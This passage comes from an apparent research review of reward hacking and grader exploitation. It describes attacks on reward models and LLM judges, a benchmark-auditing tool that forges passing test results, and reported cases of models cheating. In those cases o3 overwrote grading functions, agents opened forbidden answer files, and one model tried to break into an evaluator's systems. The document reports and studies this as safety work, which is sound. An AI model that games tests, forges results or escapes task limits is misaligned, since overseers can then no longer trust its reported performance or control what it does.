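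Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. The average fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the problem from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. On one set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. When the judge can see the problem, it may solve it and then check its own solution against the correct answer instead of checking the model's. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

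To build the retrained judges, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and made sure that none of the ten test answers was among them. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with human markers (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

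The fragments account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its developers trained it on the same 160,000 ordinary examples without the fragments. That training alone cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the fragments cut it to 0.1%. The fragments made a bigger difference to the worst case, cutting it from 11.5% to 2.9%.

All of these rates come from a fixed list of ten answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) instead describes a search that generates answers from the judge's own next-token probabilities. It starts at the point in the prompt where the answer belongs and explores the most likely continuations, up to seven tokens long. On six open judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, it found sets of short answers with false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. The ten answers from Zhao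 and colleagues had rates of 54% to 72%. Because the judge assigns the search's answers a high probability, a model in training could plausibly produce them, unlike the strings of odd words that gradient searches find.

### Training against judges that reason

If judges fail because they respond to the surface of an answer, a judge that reasons before scoring might hold up better. Liu and colleagues tested this with a design like Gao and colleagues'. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Some of the Qwen3 judges scored answers directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three language models against each kind of judge.

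The two kinds of judge agreed with the reference about equally well on ordinary answers, but training a model against them gave very different results. With the judges that didn't reason, the judge's score kept rising while the reference score began to fall, as in the 2022 curves. With the reasoning judges, the reference score rose to a very high level on both the training questions and new ones, so by the usual test these judges had solved the problem.

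When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy, make up that policy, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high marks, even though its instructions included a rule against answers that try to manipulate the score. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also gave them high marks. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above far stronger models.

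This result undermines the main method for measuring over-optimisation. When an exploit works on both the grader and the reference, the measured over-score is close to zero, but the real one may be near the maximum. A reference score that keeps rising can mean either that training found no serious exploit or that it found one that also works on the reference, and only reading the answers showed which had happened.

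The transfer is also surprising because BITE's answers mostly failed on judges other than their target. The policies probably transferred to the reference partly because the reasoning judges had learned from the reference's own written reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that judges trained without this reasoning did not produce policies that the reference scored highly. A judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, but that can't explain the success against GPT-4.1. BITE tuned each answer separately, whereas training optimized a single strategy across many thousands of different requests. Such a strategy may be more likely to exploit a weakness that many judges share.

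### Paying a model to fool a reward model

In all of these runs, over-score was a by-product. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a model to look for it, with a method called Adv-RM. The attacking model gets a high reward for answers that the target reward model, R₁, scores well and a second reward model, R₂, scores badly:

maximise R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

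T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same question. An answer below this threshold earns less than any answer above it. The second reward model replaces the reference quality, so with λ = 1 the formula would estimate the over-score.

The researchers chose a λ of 8 to 12 instead. Suppose that λ is 10 and scores are in standard deviations from the average. An answer with R₁ = 4 and R₂ = 0 has an estimated over-score of 4 and gets a reward of 4. An answer with R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = −3 has a smaller estimated over-score, 3.5, but gets a reward of 30.5. Adv-RM therefore searches for terrible answers that the target rates slightly above average, rather than answers with the largest over-score. Without the uneven weighting, the success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%.

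An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking answer to an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model in the usual way, on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary training past the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
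| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each figure is based on about 50 judgements, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two methods is far larger than that. The gap was larger still in the simulated setting, which used a stricter rule that the target had to score the answer above average and the reference had to score it near the very bottom. Adv-RM produced such answers for all 128 test questions, and ordinary training did so for about 1%. Ordinary training mostly produced good answers with minor faults such as too much formatting.

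This comparison is direct evidence on whether the exploits people find show how bad the worst one is. Both methods used reinforcement learning on the same targets, with similar amounts of compute. A developer who watched only the ordinary run would have concluded that the reward model's flaws were mild. Much worse answers were already reachable, but ordinary training missed them because they scored only a little above average.

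The exploits differed by target. Skywork's reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks sometimes worked on the LLM judges too. The method also can't find an exploit that works on both R₁ and R₂, because the formula gives such an answer a low reward.

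To make reward models harder to exploit, the researchers then paired about 1,000 attacking answers with better ordinary ones, added the pairs to the training data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, this particular search no longer found successful attacks. Language models trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that performance collapsed later. The whole process used about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attacking answers made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

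### Steering an answer word by word

Adv-RM needs a full training run for each attack. REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, lets the target guide the writing of an answer directly. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts from a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, the program does the following:

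1. Take the k tokens that this model considers most likely to come next.
2. Add each one to the answer so far, and have the reward model score the result.
3. Keep the token with the highest value of r + α·log π⁻, where r is the reward, π⁻ is the token's probability under the reversed model and α sets the weight of fluency.

The program counts an answer as bad because a model with reversed preferences wrote it, without checking the answer's quality. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. Another version uses a well-behaved model and picks tokens with low reward, to find good answers that the reward model scores too low. The published formula for that version minimises r + α·log π. If α is positive, this would favour unlikely tokens, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

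REFORM clearly beat simpler methods, such as random changes and prompting an LLM, at finding undervalued good answers. It did only about as well as those methods at finding overvalued bad answers, probably because these were easy to find by any method.

Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model with failures generated from 5% of the training pairs, choosing the pairs it already ranked most confidently. They then tested it on answers with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The method used to generate the failures did not target any of these changes. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy on the altered answers than an ordinary one, and it did as well as before on unaltered answers. But the four changes were simple, and no attacker tuned them to the retrained model.

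### Varying the incentive to cheat

In both methods, the reference is another fallible model. An experiment based on the word game Codenames avoided this by using a task with an exact score. A language model sees six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed.

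A simulated overseer estimates this score and provides the reward. The experimenters deliberately gave some overseers a flaw, such as ignoring two of the four bad words. They also added a bonus proportional to the gap between the flawed overseer's score and a flawless one's. The bonus is zero when the two scores agree, so it rewards only exploiting the flaw.

| Overseer | Strength of bonus | True score | Overseer's score | Over-score |
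|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Ignores two bad words | 0 | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.44 |
| Ignores two bad words | 0.75 | 1.73 | 4.00 | 2.27 |
| Underrates two bad words | 0 | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.57 |
| Underrates two bad words | 0.75 | 1.46 | 3.94 | 2.48 |

With the overseer that ignored bad words, the bonus cut the true score by 38% but the overseer's score by only 5%. This overseer gives many clues almost the same score even though their true scores differ greatly. Ordinary training therefore gives the model little incentive to prefer one of these clues over another, and a small bonus is enough to make it choose the worst.

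For both flaws, training without a bonus found about 63% of the over-score that training with a bonus found. That is a much larger share than the Adv-RM comparison would suggest, although the Codenames experiment measured the size of over-scores and Adv-RM counted successes. The Codenames flaws affect every game, so almost any search finds them. A model rarely writes gibberish in the middle of a long answer unless it is rewarded for bad answers. How much ordinary training reveals about a grader seems to depend on whether the model already comes close to the exploit by chance.

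W can be as high as 6 in a single game, higher than either amount, because an overseer that ignores two bad words can award 6 points to a clue that is really worth 0. Each row comes from one training run with a small model, so modest differences may be due to chance.

The experimenters also tried to fix the first flaw by having a second model point out bad words that the clue might suggest, so that the overseer only had to check its objections. With this help, adding the bonus lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The remedy didn't work when the overseer misjudged how similar the words were, because the overseer's checks had the same bias.

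### Whether retraining the reward model is enough

AI safety researchers disagree about how much exploits like these matter for training. Some argue that they are mainly a problem for a reward model that never changes. In online training, developers keep collecting human judgements of the policy's latest answers and updating the reward model. A policy that begins to use an exploit then produces examples that teach the reward model to stop rewarding the exploit. These researchers conclude that adversarial tests should target the whole oversight process, including the people and tools that supply the labels. Others answer that neural networks of every kind have had adversarial weaknesses, that retraining has moved these weaknesses without removing them, and that more capable policies will be better at finding the ones that remain.

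The curves of Gao and colleagues offer some support for online training. If developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model for each, the predicted true reward becomes

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, a single reward model gives a true reward of 0.98, down from a peak of 1.36. Four stages give 4.44. These values are calculated, not experimental results. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for very large k.

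The collapsed run supports the same conclusion. A look at a handful of the latest answers would have shown that they were empty, and a few hundred corrected labels might have ended the exploit. Adv-RM's two rounds of hardening also delayed exploitation. The discouraging √(log M) growth may not apply to online training, because Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers will matter. Online training instead collects comparisons on the kinds of answers the policy has learned to produce.

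If Liu and colleagues had kept asking gpt-oss-120b for fresh labels and retrained the small judge on them, the judge would have learned to reward the invented refusals even more, because gpt-oss-120b rated those answers highly. Retraining corrects only the errors that the reward model doesn't share with the labeller. With repeated retraining, a policy will tend to end up exploiting the shared errors, because every other exploit eventually gets a low score. Defenders of online training largely accept this, which is why they want adversarial tests of the whole oversight process. Their claim is about the reward model alone, and the experiments mostly support it.

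They are less persuasive about speed and coverage. The argument holds only if new labels arrive before an exploit does serious harm and the exploit appears among the answers that people check. The first condition is safe to assume for padding, but not for a security hole that works the first time. The second can fail when exploits are rare. If a policy cheats on one question in 10,000, a check of 1,000 randomly chosen answers has a 90% chance of containing no examples.

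Graders are also often used without being retrained. A benchmark's judge has to stay the same for months so that results remain comparable, and best-of-n selection usually relies on a finished reward model. An exam board can't change its scorer between candidates. Any exploit that works on these graders at the start will keep working for as long as they are in use.

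## Audits of benchmark scoring software and exploits seen in use

Benchmarks tend to keep the same scoring script for months, so some researchers audit the software for weaknesses, whether or not any model has exploited them. Others give models a task with a shortcut available and count how often the models take it.

### How a coding benchmark produces a score

An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for agents, has 500 tasks. Each one gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source software project and asks for a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. The scoring script then works roughly like this:

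1. It applies the patch inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running software.
2. It restores the official test files, in case the patch altered them.
3. It runs the tests in the same container.
4. It reads the test results and marks the task as solved if the required tests passed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, point out that step 2 restores only the files on a fixed list. A patch can add a new configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that can change every result to a pass. Their nine-line version of this file fixes no bugs and passes almost every task.

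The script fails because it accepts a report that the agent's code could have written. Once that code has run beside the tests, the word "passed" in the output may come from either one, and the script has no way to distinguish them. A safer script copies the agent's finished work into a clean environment before testing it. That still isn't quite enough for programming tasks, because testing a patch means running it. The program that decides the mark should therefore run separately, store the expected outputs where the agent's code can't access them, and compare them with what that code returns.

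### An automated auditor

Wang and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program called BenchJack to look for such weaknesses. It directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) through three main stages:

1. **Map the scoring system.** The agent finds the code that runs and scores the benchmark, lists all the tasks, and notes every point where something an agent produced enters the evaluator.
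2. **Scan for flaws.** It checks the benchmark against eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary tools that search code for risky patterns. It records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Build and verify an exploit.** It writes a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, runs it, and revises it to pass more of them.

The last stage matters because a suspected flaw is hard to confirm by reading code, whereas anyone can check a score.

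Some ways of getting a high score would prove nothing. A person who edits the benchmark before running it can get any result they like. Each exploit therefore has to follow three rules:

- It must start the benchmark in the official way.
- It must use a default or minimal agent that doesn't alter the benchmark beforehand.
- It may use only information that a model could see during the test, and only actions that a model could take.

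These rules restrict what the exploit does, but not the information BenchJack uses to design it. BenchJack can read all the scoring code, while a model taking the test may have access to none of it. This difference is smaller for public benchmarks, since their scoring code may have been in the model's training data.

At least one exploit seems to be only loosely within the rules. In the attack on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a stand-in program supplies both the agent's responses and the LLM judge's. A model under test can't normally supply the judge's responses. But the agent can also access WebArena's correct answers, so the high score may not depend on controlling the judge.

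The table lists the eight classes of flaw, with an example of each. The last column gives the number of benchmarks, out of ten, in which that class of flaw was one of the main causes of the exploit.

| Flaw | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | A file added by the agent changes how the tests run | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers | 2 |
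| The evaluator runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench executes some submitted answers | 2 |
| An LLM judge may obey the answer | WebArena puts the answer in the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the instructions | 0 |
| Text matching is too loose | One long list of common short answers passes many WebArena tasks | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench doesn't record a failure when a submission crashes the scoring code | 1 |
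| The evaluator accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance | 4 |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Part of AgentBench runs with administrator rights and can control other containers on the same machine | 0 |

The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks in programming, machine learning, web browsing, desktop computing and other areas. BenchJack produced a working exploit for every benchmark and near-perfect scores on nine of them, without solving any tasks. Its exploit scored below 90% on AgentBench because that benchmark mixes several kinds of task, and the database part was the only part where the exploit passed every task.

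BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. This figure is less certain than the scores because a successful exploit confirms only the flaws it uses. An AI agent judged the rest to be flaws by reading the code.

A separate Berkeley audit from April 2026 covered eight benchmarks, and its figures shouldn't be combined with these. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, reports that one of the audit's exploits scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by forcing every test to report a pass.

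For most of these tasks, BenchJack's result shows how large the worst case is. When a task is scored either 0 or 1, passing worthless work is the largest possible over-score, so B equals W. The exploits also took little effort to find. With LLM judges and reward models, the steepest exploits tended to be mild and the severe ones took more searching, but in benchmark scoring software, nine lines of code can be both the steepest exploit and the worst.

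The over-score can't exceed 1, so exploits of different severity can receive the same score. In AgentBench, an agent could use the code-execution flaw only to pass a task, or combine it with the unnecessary permissions to take control of the machine running the test, and the over-score would be 1 in both cases.

### Why a few design flaws matter more than many bugs

The hack rate of a benchmark is the share of its tasks that an agent can pass without doing them. If Cᵢ is the set of tasks that flaw i lets an agent pass, and the benchmark has m flaws and N tasks, then

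hack rate = |C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₘ| / N

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to its hack rate, because the hack rate is the share of tasks that at least one flaw affects. Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has 100 bugs that affect one task each, and one design flaw that affects every task. Fixing all 100 bugs would leave the hack rate at 100%, while fixing only the design flaw would lower it to 20% at most.

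Real benchmarks are similar to this example. Most of the flaws BenchJack reported affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. Running the agent's text as code was a more common flaw than a shared environment, but it often required a separate exploit for each task. A shared environment usually exposed every task at once.

Design flaws are also the flaws a model is most likely to learn to exploit during training. A trick that works on every task earns a reward each time the model tries it, whereas one that works on one task in 500 rarely earns a reward and gains the model almost nothing.

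Exploits are harder to remove when the agent and the evaluator share an environment, because a patch may stop one while leaving BenchJack able to build another.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Scoring scripts can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%.

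Others have reported this result incorrectly. Wang and colleagues write that over half of a sample had tests that incorrect solutions could pass, when the audit found tests that correct solutions could fail. The Decoder describes the flaw correctly but applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark instead of the sample. Incorrect solutions that pass may also exist, but the audit was a poor way to look for them because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail. Epoch AI warns that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, in which case the scores are too high.

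OpenAI also complained that models had learned the solutions in training. According to The Decoder, three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. These cases are hard to fit into the definition of over-score, because a memorised fix may be excellent and the script is right to pass it, but the pass is weak evidence that the model can program. The same is true of a fix that an agent copies. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4%, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fix in the project's history.

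If a benchmark is supposed to measure ability, the reference quality has to take account of how the agent got its answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), similarly argues that a measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

OpenAI at first encouraged developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of those tasks without solving any.

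### Exploits that models use without being asked

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models exploiting flaws in scoring scripts on their own initiative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was testing how well they could do software development and AI research. It counted a run as reward hacking if the model tried, successfully or not, to exploit a bug in the scoring code or subvert the task's setup instead of solving the problem.

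Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. O3's program searched the running evaluation for that answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out true. In a third, it replaced the grading function with one that always gave a perfect score.

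An early version of o3 did things like this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of METR's tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs, or 30.4%. All 39 came from three tasks:

- 21 of 21 runs on speeding up a program for training language models
- 12 of 28 runs on building a system to solve programming-contest problems
- 6 of 24 runs on the graphics chip program

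METR found no cases in the other 55 runs, so the 30.4% is an average over very different tasks. It covers only o3 on RE-Bench, but Wang and colleagues misreport it as a rate of over 30% for both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet across evaluation runs in general.

METR suggests that RE-Bench had the higher rate because the model could read the benchmark's entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run them.

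The true rates may be higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, used another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs, and then had people review the runs found by either method. When it tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other caught.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where it had cheated in all 21 runs. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. O3 understood the request in at least some of these tasks. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the GPU program was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

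The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar behaviour in newer models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In the tests, models look for a hidden "flag" in a computer system, and AISI counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's limits. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that these rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

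One of AISI's models ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The testers had set up its task wrongly, and nobody could have solved it. A test that fails correct answers puts an agent in a similar position, since honest work can't pass it.

### Planting the shortcut

METR and AISI mostly had to find cheating in tests built for another purpose. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the tasks in *CheatBench* with a shortcut already in place, so they knew what to look for. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, leaves a clue to the shortcut, and has a definition of which action counts as cheating. One of the incidents that prompted the work came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI named reward gaming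 as a contributing factor.

In one task, the agent enters a tournament in which players use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but opening the file is cheating.

CheatBench has ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, chess, business documents and software engineering. Nine of them count cheating attempts, while the tenth, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards what the user believes or has invested in. The overall rate is the unweighted average of all ten.

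Overall rates of attempted exploits for the nine agents in the main comparison ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. An attempt generally counts even if the agent gains nothing from it. In the mathematics tasks, nobody grades the proof, and looking inside an archive said to contain one counts as an attempt. In a protein design task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next command.

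CheatBench's cheating rates are high partly because honest work can't succeed on many of the tasks. In a task about locating a photograph, the coordinates scored as correct are unrelated to where it was taken. The checker for a task about counting puzzle pieces rejects the true number, a drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth, and a protein design checker accepts only the planted designs. Phan and colleagues try to make success look possible so that the agent doesn't realise this. The benchmark therefore measures what an agent does after honest work has repeatedly failed, and cheating rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower.

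Agents also cheated less when the task looked possible. In a separate chess test, the original prompt asked them to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to ask about ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each rate is based on 20 games.

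Reminders worked far better than they had with o3, though not for every model. A sentence telling the agent to do its own work cut GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 4.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, credits developers with making models follow instructions very closely, which fits GPT-6 Astra's result better than Gemini's.

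The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions, also affected how often the model cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs on average with its developer's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. On the creative writing tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Each rate therefore describes the model and harness together, not the model alone.

Phan and colleagues found no sign that agents cheat less when they suspect a trap. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they voiced such a suspicion, compared with 62.3% of the other runs. This may be because the suspicion comes up more often in runs where the agent has already found the shortcut.

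### Why two trackers give the same model different rates

The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The company also runs private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, which Gray Swan describes as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get a favourable outcome without completing the intended task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

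Three models with published rates appear under the same name in both CheatBench and the tracker.

| Model | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, lowest and highest category | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 0% to 62% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 11% to 100% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% to 100% | 62.8% |

Both sets of tests put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two models, but they differ on which of those two is worse. GPT-6 Astra's 47% on CheatBench seems to conflict much more with the tracker, but GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version, and its developer may have changed its behaviour between the two releases.

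The choice of tasks alone could explain all of these differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate ranges from 5% to 100% across CheatBench's categories. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's overall rate comes from the mathematical research category, and without it the model's average would be under 6%.

The definitions differ as well. An agent that opens the forbidden file but then does its own work has cheated under CheatBench's rules, though it may not have hacked anything under Gray Swan's definition because it completed the task. The wording of the prompts could matter just as much, since one extra sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's rate on CheatBench by a factor of 11. Running a model once through both sets of tasks with the same harness, then judging every transcript by both definitions, would show how much each difference contributes.

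As with averages over a list of tricks, a 4% cheating rate across 25 scenarios could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the others.

### What an audit would have predicted

Audit results and observed agent behavior can be compared directly on SWE-bench Pro, because CheatBench takes its software engineering tasks from it. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task in the benchmark. On 20 of those tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix or tampered with the scoring, even though the fix was available in the project's history or online. DeepSeek V4 Pro did one or the other on 68% of its tasks. Today's agents therefore differ widely in how often they seek an undeserved pass, even though one is available on almost every task.

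Observed rates are mainly useful for comparing finished models. A developer who plans to train a model on the same scoring script should pay more attention to the audit, because training rewards whatever passes. Observed rates also go out of date. When locating photographs in CheatBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated and Gemini 3.8 Flash always did, so the task would have looked safe to anyone who had tested only the older model. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models noticed fewer of the clues and acted less often on those they did notice.

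An audit like BenchJack's would have predicted many of the exploits that models have been seen using. O3 could replace the grading function and redefine equality because its code ran in the same environment as the scorer. IQuest-Coder-V1 could copy fixes because it had access to the answers. *Every Model Cheats* cites an earlier study of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had relied on finding published solutions online or overwriting tests, which the same two flaws made possible.

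This record is less impressive than it seems. Wang and colleagues drew up their list of eight classes by studying past incidents, including METR's examples and IQuest-Coder-V1, so the list was bound to cover them. A fair test of prediction would use exploits that models discovered after the list was finished, on benchmarks that BenchJack had already examined.

Auditing scoring software for flaws would not predict all of the observed behaviour. In many runs of METR's programming-contest task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were there. METR still counted these runs because it thought o3 had probably picked up the habit in training.

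The attempt to break into AISI's systems is a harder case. Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers recommends cutting off internet access that a task doesn't need, which might have prevented it. But BenchJack searches the benchmark's own code for ways to get the highest score. When a nine-line file already earns full marks, attacking the computers around the benchmark, or another company's, can't raise the score, so BenchJack's search isn't directed toward such attacks.

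Auditing software also helps little when people do the grading. Mazeika's team first noticed models taking shortcuts in an earlier project, the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance jobs. An agent that should have built a 3D model might instead use an image generator to fake a picture of one. A scan of the scoring code would not find this weakness, because it lies in how much a client can tell from looking at the picture.

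## What theory and statistics say about the worst exploit

The exploits a search finds give only a lower bound on W, the largest possible over-score. An upper bound must hold for every answer, including those nobody tried.

A fixed scale limits how far a grader can over-score an answer. A judge that marks from 1 to 10, for example, can't over-score anything by more than 9 points. Reward models have no maximum score, so they don't have even this bound. A tighter bound requires either a check of every answer, which is practical for little beyond single tokens, or a mathematical proof about the grader. A tester who has neither can use statistics to bound how often exploits turn up, but not how bad they are.

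### Proofs that cover every answer

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because neural networks consist of simple parts. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a tester assumes which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the network becomes a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find.

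In an invented example, a scorer has two such units and sees one feature of the answer, a, between 0 and 1:

score = ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1 − a)

There are four cases:

- With only the second unit on, a is at most 0.5 and the score is 1 − a, which is never above 1.
- With both on, a is between 0.5 and 1 and the score equals a, which is never above 1.
- With only the first on, a must be 1, and the score is 1.
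- Both units can't be off at once.

So no answer scores above 1. Two units gave four cases, and n units can give 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a program that avoids most of this work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They used it on 45 prototype collision-warning networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units and five input numbers. The program proved, for example, that one network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Reward models are much larger than these networks, with billions of weights and inputs of thousands of tokens.

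Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They start from a standard logic puzzle, deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list of n. They then build a network that counts the satisfied conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding the highest output of any network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Because the result concerns the hardest networks, it doesn't show that any particular reward model is hard to check. Reluplex did much better on the aircraft networks than the worst case would suggest.

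Graders pose a further obstacle because such a proof bounds the grader's score, g, but the over-score is g − q, and nobody has a formula for q, the quality of an essay. A proof can therefore bound the over-score only on answers whose quality is obvious from their form, such as blank answers or answers that are the same for every question. Designers of scoring scripts, by contrast, can rule out some exploits without searching for them. For example, if the agent's code can't write to the results file, the agent can't forge the results by that route.

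### Planted flaws that testing can't find

Testing is weaker still if the supplier of a grader is dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can hide a backdoor in it, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved after a tiny change. One of their methods uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

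1. The company trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a part that treats some of the input as a message and some as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its honest answer. If it is valid, the added part changes the answer.
4. To get an application approved, the company changes minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they form a valid signature.

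For a tester without the secret key, finding even one input on which the classifier misbehaves is as hard as forging a digital signature. This is true even if the tester can read the classifier's full description, although they might then notice the signature check and become suspicious. The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on these functions.

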